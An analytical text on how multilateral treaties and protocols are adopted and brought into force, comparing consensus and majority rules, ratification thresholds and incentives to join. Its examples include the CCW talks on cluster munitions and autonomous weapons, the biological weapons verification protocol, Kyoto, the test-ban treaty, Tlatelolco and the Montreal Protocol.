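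The proposed protocol on cluster munitions failed because about fifty states, many of them parties to the stricter treaty, refused to accept it. They said that a new protocol permitting weapons they had just banned would make those weapons respectable again. Under a consensus rule, any state can block a protocol, including states that want stricter limits, and here they stopped the largest military powers from accepting modest ones. Whether that was wise depends on how many old cluster munitions the protocol would have made those powers give up. Many of the pre-1980 stocks were nearing the end of their useful life, so those powers might have scrapped most of them anyway. Still, the protocol would have obliged them to do so, and no such obligation exists today.

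| Text | How negotiators could decide | Main content | United States, Russia, China |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW blinding lasers protocol, 1995 | Consensus only | Ban | All are parties |
| CCW amended mines protocol, 1996 | Consensus only | Limits on design and use | All are parties |
| Ottawa treaty, 1997 | Two-thirds vote if necessary | Ban on antipersonnel mines | None is a party |
| Cluster munitions convention, 2008 | Two-thirds vote if necessary | Ban | None is a party |
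| Draft CCW cluster munitions protocol, 2011 | Consensus only | Ban on older stocks, limits on newer ones | Not adopted |

Whether the large powers joined the treaties in the table probably depended more on the weapon than on the voting rule. They opposed a ban on mines and cluster munitions whatever the forum, and had no great objection to banning blinding lasers. The voting rule determined whether the states that wanted a ban could adopt one.

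### Autonomous weapons in the CCW

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The law of war already applies to these weapons, but states disagree about whether the weapons need their own protocol.

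The CCW parties first took up lethal autonomous weapons in 2013 and held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 they set up a formal group of governmental experts. The group's instructions have changed slowly. Its 2021 instructions, reprinted in United Nations (2022), were to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Its 2023 instructions, given in United Nations (2025), were to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument here can be anything from a treaty to a political declaration.

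The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally characterises an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The group worked on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was. It adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting, recorded in a United Nations transcript.

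The CCW parties spent little time on the subject in 2025. Their annual meeting, held in a shortened format, lasted 31 minutes, according to *CCW Report*, published by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. But support for negotiations was growing. By August 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate, 66 of them CCW parties. The UN General Assembly had meanwhile asked the parties, in resolution 80/57, to complete their work on the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

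All of this led up to the Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Review conferences take place every five years and can launch negotiations on a protocol. Governments and campaigners had proposed several timetables:

| Proposed by | Timetable | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots | One year | A binding protocol |
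| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | 25 days of talks in 2027 | A draft protocol in 2027 |
| Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, chair-designate of the responsible committee | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| United States | Five years | Non-binding guidelines |

The campaigners' proposal comes from Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Magnus Løvold describes the seven states' plan in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) and the Peruvian draft in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. He also reported that on 29 October, 163 countries in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted for a resolution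 on autonomous weapons.

#### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

On the first day Russia objected to the agenda, which delayed the start, and the United States put forward its five-year plan, according to WUWM's *Killer robots* (2026). A clear majority supported Schialer's approach of negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. What happened to it is easiest to follow in the wording. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described the successive drafts:

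| When | What the states would do |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument presumed to be a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
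| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The convention was already a framework, and hardly anyone seemed to know what a "framework protocol" within it would be. Løvold attributes the last changes to Russia, whose head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions to agree to any negotiations. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, confirmed that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS.

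Accounts agree on the main opponents of a binding protocol. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main states blocking it. In a Guardian report relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 in *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the Americans had looked for a text that everyone could accept. The same report lists China and Iran among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one, and Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the opponents of binding rules. WGCU, however, listed France and Germany among at least 50 countries calling for a strict timetable to agree on such rules. Both may be partly right, because a government can support a timetable for talks and still prefer a weaker result.

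The parties also held the hardest negotiations behind closed doors, and the conference's rules kept out several interested states that had not joined the convention. Egypt, which signed the CCW but never ratified it, protested loudly on the last day.

#### What the 2026 mandate allows

The parties gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, which could be a binding protocol (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open". She acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules, and urged states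 to find a way to act on the 163 countries' call. Beatrice Fihn, a campaigner who founded Lex International, described the decision as "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

Both reactions are defensible. In five years the object of the experts' work has changed from "possible measures" to "elements of an instrument" to "an instrument", which is some progress. But the verb is the same as in 2021, and Russia or the United States will have at least three more opportunities to object, because the group needs consensus on the content and on a recommendation that the result be binding, and the parties then need consensus to adopt it. Even if all three steps succeed by late 2028, the protocol would probably bind nobody before 2031, since the last three CCW texts took between two and a half and three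 years to enter into force.

Russia objected even though no protocol could bind it without its consent and a decision to negotiate would not have settled what the protocol contained. This is good evidence that governments value the power to stop a text in addition to the power to stay out of it.

### The biological weapons protocol that nobody adopted

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no system for checking whether its parties comply. From 1995 a group open to all parties negotiated a protocol to add one. By the spring of 2001 its chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a complete draft of about 200 pages. It would have required each party to declare its most relevant sites, such as biodefence programmes and high-containment laboratories. A new international organisation would have visited a random selection of those sites, asked about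 unclear declarations, and investigated suspected violations.

In July 2001, after more than fifty states had spoken in favour of finishing the protocol, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it and said the United States would not accept the draft even with changes. He argued that the measures could not catch a cheater, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. He also said that visits could expose trade secrets and reveal weaknesses in American defences against biological attack, and that the text might undermine controls on the export of dangerous materials and equipment.

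Supporters replied that nobody had promised that detection would be certain. They argued that a government hiding a weapons programme inside a declared laboratory would have to prepare a false explanation and worry about the next visit, while one hiding it elsewhere would risk an investigation. The draft let the host limit what visitors could see, and the chemical industry had been subject to more intrusive inspections since 1997 under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States had ratified. Supporters also complained that American negotiators, who now called the visits too weak, had spent years weakening them.

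The Americans were right that biological weapons are unusually hard to find. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had far greater powers than the protocol would have given, yet Iraq did not admit until 1995 that it had run an offensive programme. But the inspectors' questions about missing growth media, the nutrients used to grow bacteria, did a lot to force that admission, which supports the claim that partial checks can work. The concern about secrets is harder for an outsider to assess. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the United States had been running secret biodefence projects, including one to build a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Critics saw these projects as the real reason for refusing visits, while defenders saw them as a good example of what a legitimate programme would need to protect.

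The other states could in principle have adopted the draft elsewhere without the United States, as the Ottawa group had done with mines four years earlier, but they did not. Part of the reason was that they agreed on the text less than it appeared. China, Iran and others had unresolved objections of their own, especially about export controls. The absence of the United States also mattered more than it had for mines. Clearing mines helps the people who live near them whether or not the United States does the same, but a system of declarations and visits exposes its members to scrutiny, and they would get much less in return if the country with the largest biotechnology industry stayed outside. At the end of 2001 the United States tried to terminate the group's mandate, and the review conference was suspended for a year. In 2022 the parties set up a new working group that returned to verification,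 but the convention still has no verification system.

### What speaks for each procedure

The best argument for consensus is that large powers may join a text that none of them has blocked. The United States, Russia and China are parties to all three texts the CCW adopted after 1980. Consensus also reassures a hesitant government when it first decides whether to join the framework. However, it lets the least willing participant set the pace. The CCW has not banned a weapon since 1995, and its 2003 protocol on explosives left behind after a war mostly deals with clearing them up. A determined chair can sometimes declare consensus over a lone objection, as the Mexican presidency did when Bolivia objected at the 2010 climate conference, but most chairs would not try this if Russia objected.

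Adopting protocols by a qualified majority, usually two-thirds or three-quarters, keeps negotiations within the framework's institutions and prevents any single state from blocking a protocol. The case for this rule is strong when protocols are opt-in, because outvoted states take on no duties. Drafters have to settle the rule early, however, because a body that works by consensus can only switch to majority voting by consensus. The parties to the UN climate convention have operated without an agreed voting rule for matters of substance since their first conference in 1995. Majority voting may also lead a government that fears pressure from an unwelcome protocol to refuse the framework as well.

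The CCW may already contain a partial way around the veto. With 128 parties, a majority under Article 8 is 65, and Stop Killer Robots counted 66 that were ready to negotiate. On the coalition's reading, those states could require a conference on a new protocol, open to all states, including ones like Egypt. But they would have only one vote to spare, and states willing to negotiate may not be willing to force the issue against Russia and the United States. The conference would also have to resolve whether it could adopt the protocol by vote. If it could, the result would be an ordinary CCW protocol.

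A separate conference lets willing states choose their own participants and rules, and it is fast. The Ottawa landmine ban took less than a year from Axworthy's invitation to an adopted text, and the cluster munitions ban took fifteen months from the first conference in Oslo. Løvold and other supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons now want to negotiate it this way. A separate conference suits problems where each member's restraint is useful by itself. It offers much less when a system depends on reciprocal inspection or on limiting a race among a few leading states, as the biological weapons negotiators seem to have concluded.

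The fourth route is the UN General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat and none has a veto. It can give a conference a mandate to negotiate, or adopt a text that another body has blocked. In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that works by consensus. Australia took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it three weeks later by 158 votes to 3. A treaty adopted this way is not a protocol to the CCW or any other framework, so it needs its own budget and meetings. A mandate also requires a resolution, and some of the 163 governments that voted in October 2026 might hesitate to move the talks out of Geneva.

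States have also combined consensus negotiation with a majority vote. The United States agreed in 2009 to negotiate an arms trade treaty on condition that the conference worked by consensus. The negotiators therefore wrote a text that the United States could accept. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it in March 2013, supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. The United States voted in favour and signed the treaty but never ratified it. Russia and China both abstained; China joined seven years later, but Russia has stayed out.

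## Setting the ratifications needed for entry into force

An entry-into-force condition can let a state block a protocol even after losing the vote on its text. The invented air pollution protocol needed five ratifications out of a possible nine, and it took effect a little over two years after its adoption. Suppose its drafters had instead required ratification by states with 60% of the region's emissions, and half of those emissions came from state I. The protocol could not then have entered into force without state I, even if the other eight states had all ratified it.

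The simplest condition for entry into force is a minimum number of ratifications. A double threshold also requires the ratifying states to account for a minimum share of the regulated activity. Drafters can instead list particular states that must all ratify or, more rarely, set a demanding condition and let each state waive it for itself.

| Kind of condition | Treaty | What must happen first | Adopted | In force | Years |
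|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple count | Cartagena Protocol, Art. 37 | 50 ratifications, then 90 days | Jan 2000 | Sept 2003 | 3.6 |
| Simple count | High Seas Treaty, Art. 68 | 60 ratifications, then 120 days | June 2023 | Jan 2026 | 2.6 |
| Double threshold | Montreal Protocol, Art. 16 | 11 ratifications, from states with "at least two-thirds of 1986 estimated global consumption"; not before 1 January 1989 | Sept 1987 | Jan 1989 | 1.3 |
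| Double threshold | Kyoto Protocol, Art. 25 | "Not less than 55 Parties", including developed countries with at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions; in force on the 90th day | Dec 1997 | Feb 2005 | 7.2 |
| Double threshold | Paris Agreement, Art. 21 | 55 parties with an estimated 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions; in force on the 30th day | Dec 2015 | Nov 2016 | 0.9 |
| Named states | Nuclear test-ban treaty, Art. XIV | Ratification by all 44 states in Annex 2, then 180 days | Sept 1996 | Not in force | Over 30 so far |
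| Individual waiver | Treaty of Tlatelolco, Art. 29 (originally 28) | Four requirements, any of which a state may waive for itself | Feb 1967 | Apr 1968 for two states, Oct 2002 for the whole region | 1.2 and 35.7 |

The time a treaty takes to enter into force depends on much more than the ratifications it requires. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement both required 55 parties and 55% of emissions, yet Kyoto took eight times as long.

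### Counting states

The Cartagena Protocol governs trade in living genetically modified organisms, such as seeds. Its fiftieth ratification came in June 2003 from Palau, a Pacific state of about 20,000 people, according to UNEP's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety Takes Effect 11 September* (2003). Palau was also the first state to ratify the High Seas Treaty, which covers marine life in the roughly two-thirds of the ocean outside national waters. Governments took almost two decades to negotiate that treaty, but it received its sixty ratifications within two years of opening for signature, as IISD's *With 60 Ratifications, BBNJ Agreement to Enter into Force in January 2026* records. The United States, China, Russia and Japan were not among the sixty.

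A treaty that enters into force after a set number of ratifications, from any states, is very hard to block. The High Seas Treaty needed 60 ratifications and was open to roughly 195 states, so about 136 would have had to stay out to stop it.

A threshold based only on the number of ratifications can be met without the most important countries, because Palau counts as much as China. An older list of the Cartagena Protocol's 159 parties, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, does not include the United States, Canada, Argentina or Australia, all of which export genetically modified crops. Their absence hurt the protocol less than we might expect, because many of its rules concern a government's decision to let a shipment in. A Canadian exporter selling to a party has to satisfy that party's rules whether or not Canada has joined. A cap on emissions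 gives parties no similar control over countries that stay out.

### Counting shares: the Kyoto arithmetic

A double threshold is meant to prevent a treaty from taking effect without the states that matter most, but it also gives those states a veto. If the treaty requires ratification by states holding a share *s* of the regulated activity, any state or group holding more than 1 − *s* can block it by staying out. Under UNEP's published text of the Montreal Protocol, the blocking share was anything over a third of world consumption. Late in the Montreal talks, the American delegation proposed a 90% threshold, which would have lowered the blocking share to a tenth and might have given Japan or the Soviet Union a veto.

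Kyoto's drafters counted only the carbon dioxide that developed countries had emitted in 1990, because only those countries had targets. The shares were as follows:

| State or group | Share of counted emissions (%) |
|---|---|
| United States | 36.1 |
| European Union (15 members at the time) | 24.2 |
| Russia | 17.4 |
| Japan | 8.5 |
| Canada | 3.3 |
| Poland | 3.0 |
| Australia | 2.1 |
| All others | 5.4 |

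Only states with more than 45% of the counted emissions between them could block the protocol, so no single state had a veto at first. In March 2001, President George W. Bush rejected the protocol. That left countries with 100 − 36.1 = 63.9% of the emissions, only 8.9 points above the 55% needed. Without Russia as well, the remaining countries could reach at most 63.9 − 17.4 = 46.5%, so the US rejection gave Russia a veto.

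Japan, with 8.5%, fell just short of a veto, but it could have blocked the protocol together with Canada, Poland or Australia. The remaining supporters, led by the European Union, had to satisfy all of them. In July 2001 Japan and Canada obtained generous credits for carbon their forests absorbed. Russia held out for more, and at Marrakesh that November it got its annual forest allowance raised from about 17.6 million to 33 million tonnes of carbon. According to a United Nations history of the protocol, the detailed rules produced at Marrakesh led to its later ratification.

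The requirement for 55 parties caused little trouble. Iceland's ratification met it on 23 May 2002, as Akarinohon's *List of Kyoto Protocol signatories* notes. But only three of those 55, the Czech Republic, Romania and Iceland, had an emissions target under the protocol, according to the United Nations record of ratifications. The European Union's members ratified on 31 May and Japan on 4 June. Australia announced that month that it would not. After Canada and Poland ratified in December, the share of emissions counted towards entry into force was about 44%, and the parties were waiting for Russia to ratify.

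Russia stood to gain a lot from Kyoto. Its target was to keep emissions at their 1990 level, and they had already fallen by about a third as Soviet industry collapsed, so it could sell its unused allowances to other countries. But the United States would probably have been the largest buyer, and its refusal to ratify made the allowances worth much less. This gave Russia reason to seek other benefits in return for ratifying. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO), and President Vladimir Putin said the same day that the EU's flexibility would help Kyoto's prospects. Observers widely described the agreement as what Russia received in exchange for ratifying. Neither side published any such bargain, but Putin's remark strongly suggests that the two decisions were linked. Russia deposited its ratification on 18 November 2004, and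 the protocol took effect on 16 February 2005, though Russia didn't join the WTO until 2012.

The drafters of the Paris Agreement kept Kyoto's two thresholds but counted the whole world's emissions. On that measure China had about 20%, the United States 18% and Russia 7.5%, so even China and the United States together could not have blocked the agreement. Both joined on the same day in September 2016, the European Union followed in early October, and the agreement took effect four days before Americans elected Donald Trump, who had promised to leave it. The wider count does not fully explain this, because the targets were not binding and ratifying therefore committed countries to less than it had under Kyoto. Still, what drafters measure can matter as much as the percentage they require, and the same would be true of an AI protocol that counted computing power.

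### Can a threshold stop free riding?

A ratification threshold can keep a treaty from taking effect with too few states. Economists have also asked whether it can make a state join when it would rather leave the work to others. A small game shows how this could happen.

Ten identical states share one atmosphere. If a state restrains its emissions, it gives up 4 and provides a benefit of 1 to each of the ten, itself included. When *k* states restrain their emissions, each of them gets *k* − 4 and each of the others gets *k*.

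| States acting | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 54 |
| 10 | 6 | – | 60 |

Without a treaty, no state restrains itself, because a state that stops saves 4 and loses 1, which leaves it 3 better off whatever the others do. All ten end up with 0, although each would get 6 if they all restrained themselves. A treaty that binds each state as soon as it ratifies does not help, because a state is still 3 better off staying out.

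Now suppose the treaty takes effect only when five states have ratified. If exactly five ratify, each gets 1. If any of the five refused, the treaty would not take effect and that state would get 0, so each does better by ratifying. A sixth state will not join, because it gets 5 as an outsider and would get only 2 as a member. With the threshold, the ten states together get 30 of the possible 60 units of benefit. But the threshold does not determine which five states ratify. Each would rather be an outsider, so all ten may wait for others to ratify.

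At a threshold of ten, the treaty enters into force only if every state ratifies. If the others ratify, a state gets 6 by ratifying and 0 by refusing. Ratifying is also safe, because a state owes nothing if any other state refuses. If all ten believe the treaty's terms will be applied, all ten ratify and none free rides.

Suppose, however, that nine have ratified and the tenth refuses. The treaty requires the nine to give up and get 0. They would do better to write a new treaty among themselves, which would give them 9 − 4 = 5 each, so their threat to give up is not credible. The tenth state would then get 9 for doing nothing, compared with 6 for joining. If it expects the nine to act in their own interest, it will refuse, and so might any of the others.

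The same problem arises at every threshold from ten down to six, because the states left after one refusal would still gain by continuing. It disappears at five, because one refusal leaves four states, which would get 4 − 4 = 0 by continuing and so lose nothing by giving up. Five is therefore the highest credible threshold, but it leaves half the benefit unrealized.

This is a simplified version of a general result. *International Climate Change Agreements*, part of an assessment by the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, concluded that the threat to do nothing would lack credibility "in the vast majority of cases". It drew on work by Hoel, Carraro and Siniscalco, and Scott Barrett. In Barrett's 1994 model, agreements that states would keep without outside enforcement either have few members or achieve little more than the states would have done anyway. *Modesty pays* (Finus,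 2004) pointed out that the standard model cannot explain the near-universal membership of the Montreal Protocol, and listed minimum participation clauses among the changes theorists have made to the model.

Other researchers treated the threshold as something states choose. Black, Levi and de Meza (1993) studied what minimum level of ratification would be best for a climate treaty. They found that the best level did not change much with circumstances, and that having many countries involved might even improve a treaty's prospects. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (2003; journal version 2009), modelled a game in which states set the threshold, then decide whether to sign, then choose their policies. The result is a treaty that only some states join, held together by the threshold. This helps explain why states that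 do not intend to sign may still vote for a threshold. In the ten-state game, a state that plans to stay out gets 5 if the threshold keeps five others in and 0 if the treaty collapses.

The second-stage decision to sign is only that simple if states cannot lower the threshold after one of them refuses. The nine states in the game can rewrite their treaty freely, whereas real governments would have to negotiate a new text and ask their parliaments to approve it. That makes the threat that the treaty will fail if a state refuses somewhat more believable than it looks in the game, but it also means that a failed treaty may never be revived.

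People do not always take the gains that theory predicts. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, a 2015 experimental analysis, tested a game in which the players themselves set the membership requirement. The requirement worked very well when the best result needed everybody. When the best result needed only some of them, players often deliberately blocked profitable agreements, possibly because they resented the free riders. In the ten-state game, that would mean giving up a gain of 1 to stop five outsiders from getting 5. Governments may behave differently from laboratory players, but the US Senate raised a similar objection before Kyoto.

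Actual membership also differs from what the theory predicts. In the game, no state joins once the threshold has been met, but Kyoto needed 55 parties and now has 192. The IPCC took such figures as further evidence that thresholds do not cause states to join, and suggested that thresholds may serve mainly to coordinate states that already want to. This seems right for Kyoto, since most of its parties had no target and therefore little reason to stay out. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules gave states a separate reason to join.

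A threshold does protect early members, even if nobody believes a threat. If the treaty in the game took effect with two ratifications, those two states would each get 2 − 4 = −2. With a threshold of five, no member ends up worse off than it would have been without a treaty. A government can ratify early and tell its parliament that the country will not be acting alone. This protection is probably the most reliable benefit of a threshold, and a moderate threshold is enough to provide it.

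### Speed against coverage

The game assumes that every state prefers a treaty with all ten members to no treaty. Suppose one state loses 12 from restraint instead of 4. Even if all ten act, it would get 10 − 12 = −2, so it will refuse, and a treaty with a threshold of ten won't enter into force. With a threshold of nine, the other states could go ahead without it and get 5 each.

The more states a treaty requires to ratify it, the less likely it is to enter into force. If a treaty names 44 states, and each has a 95% chance of ratifying within some period, the chance that all 44 do so is 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10%. Even if each state has a 99% chance, the treaty will miss that deadline more than a third of the time. If any 35 of the 44 were enough, a 95% chance for each state would make entry into force almost certain. These figures assume that governments decide independently, but in practice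 one government's refusal can give another an excuse to refuse, and one ratification can lead to several more.

Requiring fewer ratifications makes a protocol more likely to enter into force, but it lets the least willing states stay outside, and those may be the states whose restraint matters most. As with negotiating outside a framework, their absence matters less when each member's restraint is useful by itself or when members can protect themselves from outsiders.

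A low threshold can sometimes improve coverage by setting a deadline. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states. Hungary became the 65th in October 1996, which set the convention's entry into force for 29 April 1997. The United States Senate had not yet given its consent, and supporters warned that without it, American officials would have no part in setting up the new inspection body and the chemical industry would face trade restrictions. The Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect. If the convention had required ratification by the United States, the other states would have had to wait for the Senate. But two American presidents had already backed the convention, so the deadline only had to speed up ratification by a government that wanted to join.

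### The test ban after thirty years

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, is the clearest case of an entry-into-force condition that was too strict. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that the treaty cannot take effect until all 44 states named in its Annex 2 ratify it. These states were members of the Conference on Disarmament and had nuclear power or research reactors.

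The states were listed because any of them might one day be able to build a bomb. Britain, China and Russia in particular did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. India objected to being listed and said before the treaty's adoption that it would not sign, so the negotiators had good reason to think the condition would not be met when they adopted it.

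According to a declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 187 states have signed and 178 have ratified, including 35 of the 44. Reaching Critical Will's *The comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* names the other nine. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but currently have no ratification in place. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. This had not changed by September 2026, when The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reported a warning from UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu that any new test could provoke others.

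The United States Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against, when approval needed two-thirds. Russia, whose ratification is also required, ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A state can revoke its ratification before a treaty enters into force, and a longer wait gives more governments the chance to do so.

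In the meantime, the signatories pay for a Preparatory Commission, which has built most of a worldwide monitoring system. About 300 of a planned 337 stations and laboratories are working. They detect shock waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles. The system detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. The Commission's head told a UN meeting in September 2025 that its data had also helped disprove claims that earthquakes in Iran were nuclear tests (Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, 2025). But inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site under the treaty until it enters into force.

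The signatories also hold regular conferences on how to bring the treaty into force. Under Article XIV, the states that have ratified can discuss ways to speed up ratification, but they cannot remove a state from the list of those that must ratify. Their other efforts, such as ministerial meetings and a youth group, rely on persuasion.

States have refrained from nuclear testing more than the treaty's legal position might suggest. Since India and Pakistan tested in 1998, only North Korea has announced a test. Several causes may have contributed, and they are hard to separate. States that sign a treaty have an interim duty not to defeat its purpose, and the monitoring system makes a secret test of any size risky. The established nuclear powers also had less need for new tests because they had already conducted thousands between them. The holdouts have enjoyed most of the benefits of other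 states' restraint without ratifying, as one would expect from the ten-state game.

A threshold of 60 ratifications would have put the treaty into force long ago, but chiefly among states without nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine states whose ratifications are still missing have nuclear weapons, and Britain and France are the only nuclear-armed states that have ratified. Most of the other parties had already promised, under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, never to acquire nuclear explosives. The lower threshold would therefore not have solved the problem that the list was meant to solve. It would still have been worthwhile, because it would have allowed inspections on the territory of the parties and because a treaty in force is harder to abandon.

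### Letting each state waive the condition

Latin American governments had faced a similar problem in 1967 with the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. Some governments did not want to be bound until everyone else was, while others did not want to wait, and the negotiators satisfied both.

The text reproduced in ABACC's *Treaty of Tlatelolco* (2016) (ABACC is the joint nuclear inspection agency of Brazil and Argentina) sets four requirements:

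- Every eligible state in the region that existed when the treaty opened for signature must ratify it.
- Outside powers responsible for territories in the region must ratify a protocol that applies the ban there.
- All states with nuclear weapons must ratify another protocol, promising to respect the zone and not to attack its members with such weapons.
- The members must conclude safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

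On their own, these requirements would have been about as demanding as the test ban's. But every signatory may waive them, "wholly or in part", by a declaration attached to its ratification. A state that waives all four is bound at once toward others that have done the same.

Mexico ratified with a full waiver in September 1967 and El Salvador did the same on 22 April 1968, which brought the treaty into force between the two, according to a note in the United Nations' *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (1968). The treaty's agency could begin work once eleven states had waived. NTI's *Tlatelolco Treaty* dates the treaty's start to the eleventh waiver, on 25 April 1969. France did not ratify the protocol on outside territories until 1992, and Cuba, the last state in the region, did not ratify the treaty until October 2002, so without the waiver the treaty would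 have bound no state for more than 35 years.

The treaty also covers the case where a new nuclear power appears after the whole region has joined. A state that never waived the requirement about nuclear powers can then ask to suspend the treaty for itself until the new power accepts the relevant protocol. This lets a cautious government keep its condition without imposing it on its neighbours.

Waiver works well when a state is willing to accept a duty before its rivals do. Mexico had no plans for a bomb and gained some security from even a partial zone. But waiver puts no pressure on a state that prefers to wait. Brazil ratified in January 1968 without waiving anything, so the ban on nuclear weapons did not bind it until it waived the remaining requirements in 1994. It ran a secret military nuclear programme in the 1970s and 1980s.

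## Giving states a reason to join

Brazil could wait 26 years before accepting the Tlatelolco ban because it lost very little by waiting. Every opt-in protocol has this problem. The first states to ratify tend to be those with the least to change, as with the 30% sulphur cut, while states that would have to give up a lot can stay out and still benefit, in that case from cleaner air. To bring in the second group, drafters have to increase the benefits of joining or the disadvantages of staying out.

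Drafters can restrict members' trade with non-parties, offer payment (in money or technology) to states that join, or reserve some benefit for members. A trade restriction works only if outsiders want the members' markets or products. Payment needs donors who gain more from a new member than they spend on it. A reserved benefit must be one that members can withhold from outsiders, and they usually can't withhold the main benefit of an environmental treaty. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, points out that a state can set different tariffs on two countries' goods, but cannot emit different amounts of an ozone-depleting gas toward each. Drafters therefore have to add another benefit that members can withhold. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*,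 cite Scott Barrett's suggestion that members share the results of joint research only with each other. For AI, the added benefit could be access to advanced chips or AI services.

*Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a policy note for negotiators of a plastics treaty, looks for precedents for rules on trade with non-parties in the Montreal Protocol, the convention on trade in endangered species and the Basel Convention on hazardous waste. Exceptions can easily weaken such rules. Parties to the Basel Convention may not trade hazardous waste with non-parties unless they have a separate agreement with comparable safeguards. The United States signed the convention in 1990 but never ratified it, and still trades waste with Canada, Mexico and other countries under such agreements.

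### The Montreal Protocol's trade bans

In the 1980s, manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronic parts. The 1987 protocol required developed countries to halve their consumption of CFCs by the end of the 1990s and to freeze their consumption of halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. It also restricted trade in both groups of chemicals with any state that had not joined.

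The 1987 text in UNEP's *Article 4* phased in the restrictions. Parties had to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force. They then had three years to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and would stop importing those too. Within five years they had to decide whether they could also restrict products made with the chemicals but not containing them. They also had to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-parties and stop offering new subsidies or loans for exporting equipment to make CFCs.

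The rules on exports to non-parties were less uniform. From the start of 1993, developing countries that had joined could not export the chemicals to non-parties. Developed countries could, but they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their own consumption (Article 3, in Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1989). A country that sold 1,000 tonnes to a non-party would have had to use 1,000 tonnes less at home. In 1990 the parties replaced this arrangement with a ban on these exports by any party.

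| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 1989 | The protocol enters into force for 29 states and the European Community |
| January 1990 | Parties stop importing CFCs and halons from non-parties |
| June 1990 | Parties meeting in London create the Multilateral Fund and extend the export ban |
| June 1991 | China joins |
| February 1992 | South Korea joins |
| June 1992 | India joins |
| January 1993 | Parties stop exporting CFCs and halons to non-parties |
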